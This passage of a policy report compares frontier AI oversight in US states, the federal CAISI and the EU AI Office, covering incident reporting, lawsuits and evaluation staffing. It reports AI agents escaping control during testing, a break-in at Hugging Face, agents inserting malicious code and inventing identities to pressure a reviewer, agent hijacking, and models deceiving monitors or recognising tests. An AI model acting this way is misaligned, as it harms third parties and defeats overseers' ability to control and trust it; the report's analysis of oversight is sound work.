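| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
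| Who sues for these penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years; developers also pay the office's costs |
| Power to write detailed rules | Narrow | Broad |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of revenue, while the AI Act's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the penalty clauses in both laws name only large developers.

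The definition of a critical safety incident has a large gap. A developer's loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so AI agents could spend days inside another company's computers without triggering that clause. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which a company could dispute at length.

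### No state evaluators

Neither law provides for the state to test models itself or gives it a right of access to do so. New York bars large developers from operating there without a current disclosure statement, but the statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, so the requirement is a form of registration rather than safety approval.

According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but the legislature left it out of the final law.

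The states therefore rely heavily on what developers tell them. California's SB 53 provides one useful safeguard by protecting employees who work on serious safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Such an employee might reveal that a company had ignored a bad test result, but could not report a problem that no one inside the company had noticed.

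New York's office may become the more capable of the two. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the Department of Financial Services has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. It can also charge developers for its costs, so its income is steadier than that of an office that depends on the state budget. But testing whether a model can help design a pathogen takes quite different skills from checking banks' security.

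### Convergence on the milder law

New York's law originally differed much more from California's. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to the law firm Davis Polk, she signed it in December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. She signed the amendments in March 2026.

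New York's amended RAISE Act is close to a copy of California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. This looks more like the "race to the middle" that some scholars expect among states than a race to the bottom. New York gave up its ban and its large fines, but it kept a short reporting deadline and gained a law where it had none. MultiState (2025), a firm that follows state legislation, had suggested that matching laws in two big states would be harder for the federal government to displace.

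The laws could still drift apart, because New York's office can write new rules while California's mostly cannot.

There is no clear sign that a developer has relocated, or withheld a frontier model, because of California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Relocating would achieve little, because the RAISE Act covers any frontier model deployed in New York, wherever its developer is based, and SB 53's definition of a developer does not depend on where its headquarters are. To avoid either law, a company would have to give up customers in that state, just as it would have to leave the EU market to avoid the AI Act.

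The lack of departures is weak evidence of how developers would react to a costly rule. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic supported the bill, although several technology and business groups opposed it or wanted changes. xAI sued over a different California law, which makes developers disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company called such data a trade secret.

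### Federal testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal government's main office for testing frontier models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

CAISI can test unreleased models only if their developers agree. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let it test major new models before and after release. CAISI has no general power to demand access to a model, fine a developer that refuses or order a correction. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand access and can fine a provider that refuses it or ignores a request for corrective measures.

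Voluntary testing has nevertheless produced useful results. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, the product that Ireland's data protection authority had reviewed before its European launch. An attacker who combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent could take over the computer it was using about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI's specialists found them by attacking the product, and the Irish authority's review of documents and a demonstration would be unlikely to reveal such flaws.

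CAISI can also test models that anyone can download, without needing the developer's consent. Later in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and reported that agents built on the most secure of them were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. The result deserves some caution because the Commerce Department also promotes American AI abroad.

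In the United States, CAISI has evaluators at the federal level but relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily, while the states can sue developers but have no evaluators of their own. The EU's AI Act at least gives the AI Office the legal power both to evaluate models and to enforce the rules.

### Attempts to override the states

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

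Republicans tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). A bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general objected (California Attorney General's Office, 2025, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*). Congress passed the bill without the provision.

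On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California and New York laws likely targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the Justice Department can ask a court to strike one down, and agencies can attach conditions to some federal money. The privacy group EPIC has opposed each federal attempt to override state AI laws since the order, and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Congress can override state laws, so most of the fight has taken place there.

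In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois (Roll Call, 2026). In return, it would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

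Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules, receive incident reports and license independent organisations to verify developers' work. They would resemble the notified bodies that certify medical devices in Europe. If developers could choose and pay their own verifiers, the United States would risk the same forum shopping.

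The summary's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control without mentioning injury, so the bill would apparently close the gap in the state laws. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action since the House referred the bill to committees on 23 July. Unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### After the November elections

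Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They are looking for ways to prevent AI's worst harms, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). President Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds majority in each house. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees this as a chance for light regulation that both sides could accept.

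There were signs of a deal even before the vote. LaCasse writes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that senators from both parties, including Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were reportedly working on an AI safety bill in September. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think that the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. The most plausible deal would exchange stronger federal duties for limits on what states can require of developers. Much would depend on whether the federal standard was a minimum, which states could exceed, or a maximum.

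### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, after removing safeguards that it puts on its public products. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

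The complaint's title page cites two general laws that are much older than frontier AI. California's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a whole community, and Californian cities and counties have used it against makers of lead paint.

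General laws suit this case because they do not require 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 could still matter because a breach of another law can count as an unlawful practice under the unfair competition law. The state is seeking penalties and court orders requiring OpenAI to change its conduct. Such an order could affect how OpenAI tests models everywhere, so people outside California would also benefit, or be harmed if the judge made a mistake.

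California's expertise is mostly legal. The complaint names eight lawyers besides Bonta, and its introduction relies on OpenAI's admissions and public statements, along with reports of the incidents. The state did have some earlier knowledge of the company. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model, when Bonta allowed it to restructure in 2025. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, reports that a coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers from OpenAI, so California does not have to gather all the evidence alone.

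California has had trouble getting evidence from OpenAI. Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The lawsuit lets the state seek internal documents and question employees under oath, and the state can hire technical experts to interpret what it finds. That could produce a better account of what went wrong than a regulator would get from a company's summary, but it would arrive long after the attack.

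The suit fits the theory of spillovers, even though California hosts OpenAI and several of its rivals and might be expected to be lenient, as critics accuse Ireland of being. California has about 12% of the American population, a far larger share than Ireland has of the EU's. If enforcement costs 3 units and prevents 100 units of harm across the country, California gains 12 and has reason to act alone. Wyoming, with less than 0.2% of the population, would gain less than 0.2 units, so a system that relies on states depends on a few large ones. California's Attorney General also has to win elections, which makes a reputation for protecting the public more valuable.

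### The case for one federal standard

Supporters of a federal law want to spare developers from having to follow different rules in different states. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte's promise of "clear rules of the road". California accepted this reasoning within the state, since SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

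So far, however, the patchwork of state laws costs frontier developers little. A company can use the same framework and transparency report in California and New York, and it meets both states' incident deadlines if it always reports within 72 hours. Both states can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. The argument about compliance costs is mainly about what might happen later. The burden would become serious if a dozen states required different tests, or if New York's office used its rule-making power to set different requirements from California's.

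Expertise is a stronger argument for federal oversight. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows what skilled evaluators can find, and the fifty states could not each hire a team with those skills.

National security also strengthens the case for federal oversight. Evaluators need to know which information about nuclear weapons is dangerous, and much of that is secret. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, to test whether its models reveal such information. A state emergency office could not easily do this testing. This is a reason to centralise the testing, but it does not mean Congress must also stop states from requiring companies to publish a safety framework or report an accident.

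### The case for state action

In a 1932 dissent, Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis argued that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. The FRONTIER Act is the clearest evidence for this in frontier AI because, like SB 53, it relies on the concepts of frontier AI frameworks, catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. Congress could learn from a year of California's experience before deciding what to require nationally, and it could correct the definition that leaves out losses of control that look harmless.

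As state laws converge, there is less to learn from comparing them. If New York copies California, nobody learns whether New York's original ban would have worked better. The remaining differences are still worth studying. In a few years, researchers should be able to tell whether the 72-hour deadline leads to better incident reports than the 15-day deadline or only to more rushed ones.

States can also act when federal institutions do not. More than a year after California adopted SB 53, the country still had no federal equivalent. The 36 attorneys general who opposed preemption in 2025 argued that states needed to be free to apply existing laws to AI as well as write new ones, and a year later one of them sued OpenAI under existing law. The June 2026 draft would probably not have blocked that suit, because the draft targeted laws specifically about developing AI models, but a broader ban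 might have.

State oversight is only a partial safeguard. States can make companies disclose what they know and can sue them after an incident, but they cannot examine a model before release or replace CAISI if a president weakens it.

Congress could centralise the rules and testing and keep state enforcement. It did something similar for children's online privacy, where the Federal Trade Commission writes the rules but state attorneys general can also sue companies that break them. A state normally has to notify the Commission first, and cannot sue a company over a violation that the Commission is already pursuing in court. Under a similar law for frontier models, developers would have one set of duties, and a state could sue if the federal agency did not. The state would still need evidence from people able to test the model, so Congress would have to require the federal agency to share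 its findings.

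## Who has the expertise to evaluate frontier models in Europe

Unlike the American states, the EU has a supervisor with the legal power to test frontier models, the AI Office, but it is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 staff in the Office's evaluation unit in late July 2026, days before the Office's enforcement powers took effect. Some member states have begun to build their own institutes. Europe's best-known public evaluator, the UK's AI Security Institute, is outside the EU.

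### The AI Office

Other counts of the safety unit are similar. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* figure of about 40 from September. Before the powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, out of more than 140 in the whole Office. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*.

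By a rough estimate, testing every major model would occupy about 33 of the 36 people full time for a year. This assumes that ten providers each release three major models a year, and that three specialists spend the Code of Practice's 20 business days on each of the Code's four main risks (30 × 4 × 3 × 20 = 7,200 working days). The AI Office does not have to test every model, but the same people also have to read providers' documents, look into incidents and prepare cases, so they can probably test only a few models a year thoroughly.

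Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers. If 15 firms each had two resident inspectors, that alone would take up 30 of the unit's staff.

The Commission's safety unit and its unit for regulation and compliance together employ 71 people, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts there during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring the total to about 111. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 people in the two units. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, as Christoph reports.

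Some of the AI Office's growth will go to work that does not help it test whether a model can, for example, design a pathogen. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53 people to handle the Office's new responsibility for AI systems, such as chatbots, and to run a sandbox where companies can try out AI under supervision.

Hiring at the EU AI Office has been slow, and more money would only partly solve the problem. Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes recruitment taking several months, with some candidates accepting other jobs in the meantime. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance nationalities. Advertised salaries ranged from $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more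 than a million dollars a year.

The Office has still attracted good people, including Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025.

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* recommends hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay. Paying 100 specialists an extra €100,000 each would cost €10 million a year. The Commission's rigid pay scales are a harder obstacle than the cost, because an exception for AI specialists would invite similar demands from its lawyers, economists and doctors.

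### Contractors and scientific advisers

The AI Office also buys expertise. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, from the Future of Life Institute, describes a €9.08 million tender in six lots. Four cover the Code's main risks, and a fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use a model. The sixth pays for software to run tests.

For each risk, the contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could contribute to harm and what test score should cause concern. They then build tests that, according to the European Commission's tender notice, are private to the Commission. Privacy matters because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to give reassuring answers. However, a national institute cannot check the tests unless the Commission shares them.

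A consortium led by FAR.AI, a Californian research organisation, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio, one of its members, will supply ready-made biological tests, build new ones, and compare models' results with those of human experts over three years (SecureBio, 2026). Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, is working on sociotechnical risks.

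Contracts let the Office use people it could not hire because of their salary or nationality. But a three-year contract leaves less lasting knowledge inside the Office than a permanent team would, and someone in Brussels still has to judge whether the contractor's test is sound. SecureBio also has a contract with CAISI, the American federal testing office. If both governments rely on similar SecureBio tests, their agreement that a model is safe will be weaker evidence than it appears to be.

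Other specialists belong to the AI Office's Network of Evaluators. People and organisations joined by giving their consent at a workshop in December 2024 or April 2025, so membership does not prove skill. The European Commission is consulting experts on what qualifications and independence to require of outside evaluators.

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It first met shortly before enforcement began in August, and serves national authorities as well as the AI Office. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is now lead scientific adviser, a post that was still vacant in autumn 2025.

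These appointments improve the advice available to the Office more than its capacity to test models, because the 60-member panel is advisory and has no laboratory of its own. Its members could be most useful in judging whether a finished evaluation supports its conclusion.

### National institutes and authorities

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI Safety and Security Institute. According to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), it began as a "virtual" institution that draws on two existing bodies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers security, and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, covers safety. This core group was reportedly at work by early August and in contact with the AI Office and with counterparts in France and the UK.

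Germany's AI Security Institute will advise and test but not regulate. Its supporters think developers will cooperate more openly with scientists who cannot fine them. But the institute could find a serious danger and have no power to act on it. Wählisch (2026) argues in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the government must decide in advance which authority can demand corrections and when to involve the AI Office.

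Germany has not decided how broad the institute's work should be. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wants it to focus on threats from frontier models to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to examine privacy, employment, healthcare and policing as well. Their proposal would cover harms that affect many more people today. But if the institute starts with a few dozen staff, covering all these subjects would leave too few people to test frontier models.

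Pralle and colleagues raise the possibility of setting up the institute as a limited company owned by the federal government, partly so that it could pay more than the civil service does. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host it.

France established its institute, INESIA, in February 2025, according to Glacis' *France’s Implementation Status*. Like the German institute, it relies on existing organisations, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the computer science institute Inria. Neither country has yet shown that it can evaluate a new frontier model as thoroughly as the British institute can.

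Most member states are much further behind. They had until 2 August 2025 to designate the authorities that enforce the AI Act nationally, and many, including Germany, missed the deadline. A year later, the European Commission was still reminding governments to designate these authorities properly and give them enough resources. Italy and Hungary missed an earlier deadline, in November 2024, to name the bodies that protect fundamental rights where organisations use AI, while Portugal named 14 and Slovakia two.

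Late designation of national authorities has little direct effect on the supervision of models, since those authorities cannot supervise them. It matters more if the AI Office expects to borrow experts, because a country that has not chosen an authority is unlikely to have hired many. In spring 2025, Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, said that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing technical staff to companies that paid better. He also thought that even richer countries might hesitate to enforce the law against AI companies they were investing in.

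### The British yardstick

The UK has no law like the AI Act, but its AI Security Institute is a useful measure of what serious evaluation costs. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

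| | AI Office's safety unit | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 36 to about 40 | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations |
| Money for evaluation | €9.08 million in outside contracts, plus the unit's own costs | £66 million a year for the whole institute |
| Advertised pay | $55,000–$120,000 (2025), with low tax | £65,000–£145,000 (2026), or about $88,000–$196,000 |
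| Who can work there | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, subject to security checks |
| Access to models | A legal right to demand it | By agreement, often before release |
| Can it fine a provider? | Yes, through the Commission | No |

If the contractors' work is spread over three years, the AI Office's contracts come to about €3 million a year. This is roughly 4% of the British institute's annual budget, although that budget also pays for research and grants.

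The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from August 2026, lists a base salary of £74,605 at the highest level, plus a "technical allowance" of £70,395 that nearly doubles it. The allowance let the government pay specialists more without changing the salaries of other civil servants. A similar allowance might also let the Commission work around its own pay scales.

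The British institute can often test a model before its developer releases it. The AI Office's position is less clear at that stage, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before release. So a foreign institute with no legal powers may examine a model earlier than the EU's supervisor. But the institute depends on companies' goodwill. Wählisch points out that an institute that criticises a company too strongly may endanger its future access, and that companies can mention government testing in their reports without disclosing what the testers found.

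Money does not prevent accidents either. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve the code. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. Its own staff discovered the incident, published an account of it and set out to change their testing practices.

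### The case for one team

Much of the work of evaluation is the same however many countries use the results. The AI Security Institute needed thousands of staff hours to build its tests for cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse and other dangers. A team can reuse such tests on new models, although it has to keep making them harder as the models improve.

Suppose a team the size of Britain's costs €75 million a year (about £66 million). Building and updating its tests costs €40 million, keeping its own specialists, computers and secure rooms costs €20 million, and running the tests on 30 models costs €15 million. This split is invented, but any plausible one gives a similar pattern.

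| Arrangement | Cost per year (€ million) |
|---|---|
| One team | 75 |
| Two teams that share their tests | 110 |
| Two teams that build separate tests | 150 |
| 27 teams that share their tests | 985 |
| 27 teams that build separate tests | 2,025 |

One €75 million team would cost 17 cents per person across the EU's 450 million people, and 27 separate teams would cost €4.50 per person. The EU could afford even the larger sum, but a small state would find it hard to pay for a full team alone. €75 million is less than €1 per person in Germany and about €135 per person in Malta.

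The shortage of specialists is a stronger reason to pool expertise. Twenty-seven teams the size of Britain's would need about 2,700 technical staff, far more than European governments could recruit. If they divided 100 specialists equally, each country would have fewer than four, and a country with one cyber expert and one biologist would have nobody qualified to check either one's work.

Duplicate evaluations would also take up developers' time. If 27 national authorities each evaluated the same 30 models a year, developers would receive 810 requests, compared with 30 from a single evaluator. Each request needs engineers to arrange access, fix problems and answer questions. Small providers would suffer most, because they have fewer engineers to spare. Some developers might respond by giving every authority the same superficial access, which would make all the evaluations worse.

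Each additional team also creates another chance of a leak or an accident like the British one. If every team has a 1% chance of a serious incident in a year, the chance of at least one incident rises from 1% with one team to about 3% with three and 24% with 27. Poorly funded teams may have a higher chance of an incident.

### The case for several teams

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising decision-makers who sometimes make mistakes. In a polyarchy, any one of several people can approve a project, while in a hierarchy every level must approve it. A polyarchy accepts more bad projects and a hierarchy rejects more good ones, so the better choice depends on how common bad projects are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

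The same reasoning applies to evaluating models. Suppose three assessors examine a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing it. If one approval is enough, the model enters the market unless all three catch the danger, so it enters 27.1% of the time (1 − 0.9³). If all three must approve, it enters 0.1% of the time (0.1³).

Stricter rules also block more safe models. If each assessor wrongly blocks a safe model 10% of the time, the same figures apply in reverse.

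| Rule | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that the rule blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor decides | 10% | 10% |
| One approval out of three is enough | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two approvals out of three are needed | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any of these rules, if all assessors make the same mistakes | 10% | 10% |

Mutual recognition is a polyarchy, meaning that one authority's approval is enough, and forum shopping increases the risk that a dangerous model is approved. If a provider could apply to 27 authorities one after another until one approved its model, a dangerous model would get through 94% of the time, even if each authority independently caught 90% of dangerous models.

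Majority voting blocks fewer safe models and releases fewer dangerous ones than a single assessor does. Whether to require unanimity instead depends on how harmful each mistake is. Suppose that two of every 100 new models are dangerous. For every 100 models, unanimity would block about 24 more safe ones than majority voting and stop 0.054 more dangerous ones. That is about 440 safe models blocked for each dangerous one stopped, so unanimity makes sense only if releasing a dangerous model is at least 440 times as harmful as blocking a safe one. That could well be true of a model that helps people start a pandemic, but not of one that sometimes gives bad legal advice.

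Because the AI Act requires no approval before release, "passing" a model means finding no reason to act against it. If evaluators wrongly judge a model dangerous, the Office can ask for more tests before banning it, so a false alarm does much less harm than the table implies.

The calculation depends most on the assumption that the assessors' mistakes are independent. If all three use the same tests in the same way, the dangerous model passes close to 10% of the time whatever the voting rule. If half of each assessor's failures come from a gap in shared tests and half from its own mistakes, requiring all three to approve still lets through about 5% of dangerous models, and adding more assessors with the same tests could not reduce that figure.

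If a model has learned to recognise a widely used test, every team that uses that test can get misleading results. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to a model's internals does not solve this problem. A team whose test is unfamiliar to the model has a better chance of seeing how the model normally behaves.

Rost lists redundancy, a variety of institutions and the absence of single points of failure as requirements for resilient oversight. In an American example from the same paper, states choose their own software for predicting whether a convicted person will offend again, so one faulty program cannot compromise the whole country. But no organisation monitors these programs across the states, and the states do not share data on how well they work. Several European teams would need a common way to report and compare their findings for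 the Union to learn from their variety.

### Pooling without a single point of failure

The EU could appoint a lead assessor and a second assessor from different member states, as the European Medicines Agency does with its rapporteurs. At the earlier error rates, both teams would miss a dangerous model 1% of the time, both would catch it 81% of the time, and they would disagree 18% of the time. If a third team settled the disagreements, 2.8% of dangerous models would pass, the same share as under a majority vote of three teams, but the third team would assess fewer than a fifth of the models.

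Finding the teams will be difficult in practice. At present, the obvious partners for the AI Office are a months-old German institute and a French one that has published little. Each could lead on models from the other's country, so the German institute would examine Mistral's models. For an American model, the AI Office could lead and either institute could be the second assessor. With so few candidates, a rule requiring two national assessors for every model would be premature, but the Office could begin with the few models that worry it most.

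The EU would have to fund such teams to keep them running. When a national institute evaluates a model for all 27 countries, its own country pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit, so the finance ministry has a reason to underfund it. The European Medicines Agency solves this problem by sharing the fees it collects from companies with the national authorities that do the work. The AI Office could similarly pay national institutes from the EU budget.

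Secondments are easier to arrange. A country with one virologist cannot run an institute, but it can lend the virologist to the AI Office for a year, much as national banking supervisors send staff to the European Central Bank's joint supervisory teams. Secondments help with the shortage of specialists, and staff return home with new skills. However, secondments do less to prevent shared mistakes, because everyone in a joint team works on the same evaluation, often with the same methods. They can also leave a small national authority without the person it most needs.

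Teams can also share tests and run them separately. Inspect, the free testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, makes this easier, and the institute reports that governments, companies and academics around the world use its open tools. When two teams run the same test on the same model, a large difference between their scores suggests that one of them made an error or did not try hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

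This kind of replication would help with local supervisors who prefer not to investigate closely. Suppose a national laboratory runs 100 tests and skimps on ten of them. If the AI Office repeats a random quarter of the tests, it has about a 95% chance of repeating at least one of those ten. The laboratory cannot know which tests the Office will choose, so it has a reason to do all of them properly. But repeating a test cannot reveal a danger that the test was not designed to find.

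A sensible compromise is for teams to share software and routine tests but develop their own private tests for the most serious risks. In the cost example, a second team would add €35 million a year if it shared every test, €55 million if it built half of its tests itself, and €75 million if it shared none. Adding teams does not close gaps in the tests they share, so spending the extra €20 million to build half of the second team's tests separately is likely to be better value than adding a third team that uses the same tests.

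Evaluators who want to keep their test questions private normally still have to send them to the developer's computers, where the developer might see them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot that avoided this problem. AVERI, an independent research institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents others cannot read. Hardware checks let both sides approve the code before the encrypted questions and the model entered the enclave. Google did not see the questions during the evaluation, and AVERI did not see the model's parameters.

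Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions to look for content that would be harmful in Singapore. An Estonian authority could do the same for Estonian, without a large team or a copy of the model. This would keep some local knowledge in a centralised system at little cost.

The method is still limited. The pilot used a small model and a set of written questions, but some dangers appear only when an agent works for days with many tools, or when a skilled attacker changes tactics after each answer. Retraining a model or removing its safeguards also requires much deeper access than AVERI had.

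A second opinion could also come from outside the Union. The British and Australian institutes agreed in May 2026 to work together on good evaluation practice and share research findings, the AI Security Institute reports. A similar agreement between the British institute and the AI Office would give Brussels access to a more experienced team. It would not replace a second team in the EU, because the British institute may have promised a developer confidentiality, and a later British government could change the institute's priorities, as the Trump administration did with its American counterpart in 2025.

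### Knowledge that states may not share

Some of the most important knowledge for evaluating models is secret, such as which details about nuclear weapons are dangerous. Testing for cyberattacks can also involve software flaws that intelligence services know about but the public does not.

The British institute is inside the government and can use its security knowledge. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the institute's coordination with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence experts. Germany's institute will have similar connections through the BSI, and proposals for its permanent structure would tie it closely to the country's security services. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has no intelligence service of its own, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

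France is the only EU country with nuclear weapons, so it probably has knowledge that the AI Office needs and cannot develop itself. France is unlikely to share that knowledge with a multinational office in Brussels, because a government that trusts one or two allies with a secret may still refuse to share it with 26 other member states.

States could share their conclusions without sharing the secrets behind them. French specialists could test a model with classified questions, perhaps in a secure enclave, and tell the AI Office only whether the model gave meaningful help and how confident they were. The Office would then know which ability to investigate, and could ask the provider for documents or design an unclassified test of it.

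The AI Office would have trouble acting on the French result alone, because it could not check whether the questions were good or whether the threshold for "meaningful help" was sensible. If it restricted the model, the provider could go to the Court of Justice and demand to see the evidence. France would then have to disclose part of its test, or the case would weaken. France might also exaggerate a danger in a foreign model that competes with Mistral's, or keep quiet about a new hacking technique that its own intelligence service wants to use.

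A second state could reduce these doubts for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where several EU countries have classified expertise. Each state would write its own questions, test the model separately and send only its conclusion to the AI Office. If Germany and France independently reported the same danger, the Office would have a much stronger reason to investigate, even though neither had shown the other its questions. For nuclear weapons, only the UK could provide a comparable check in Europe.

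## Independence, political pressure and the first months of central enforcement

The AI Office's evaluators can report that a model is dangerous, but the Commission decides what happens to the model's provider. The Commission's 27 members are politicians with many aims besides AI safety.

### Inside the Commission

The AI Office belongs to DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "quasi-agency" because it has some freedom in its daily work but no legal independence.

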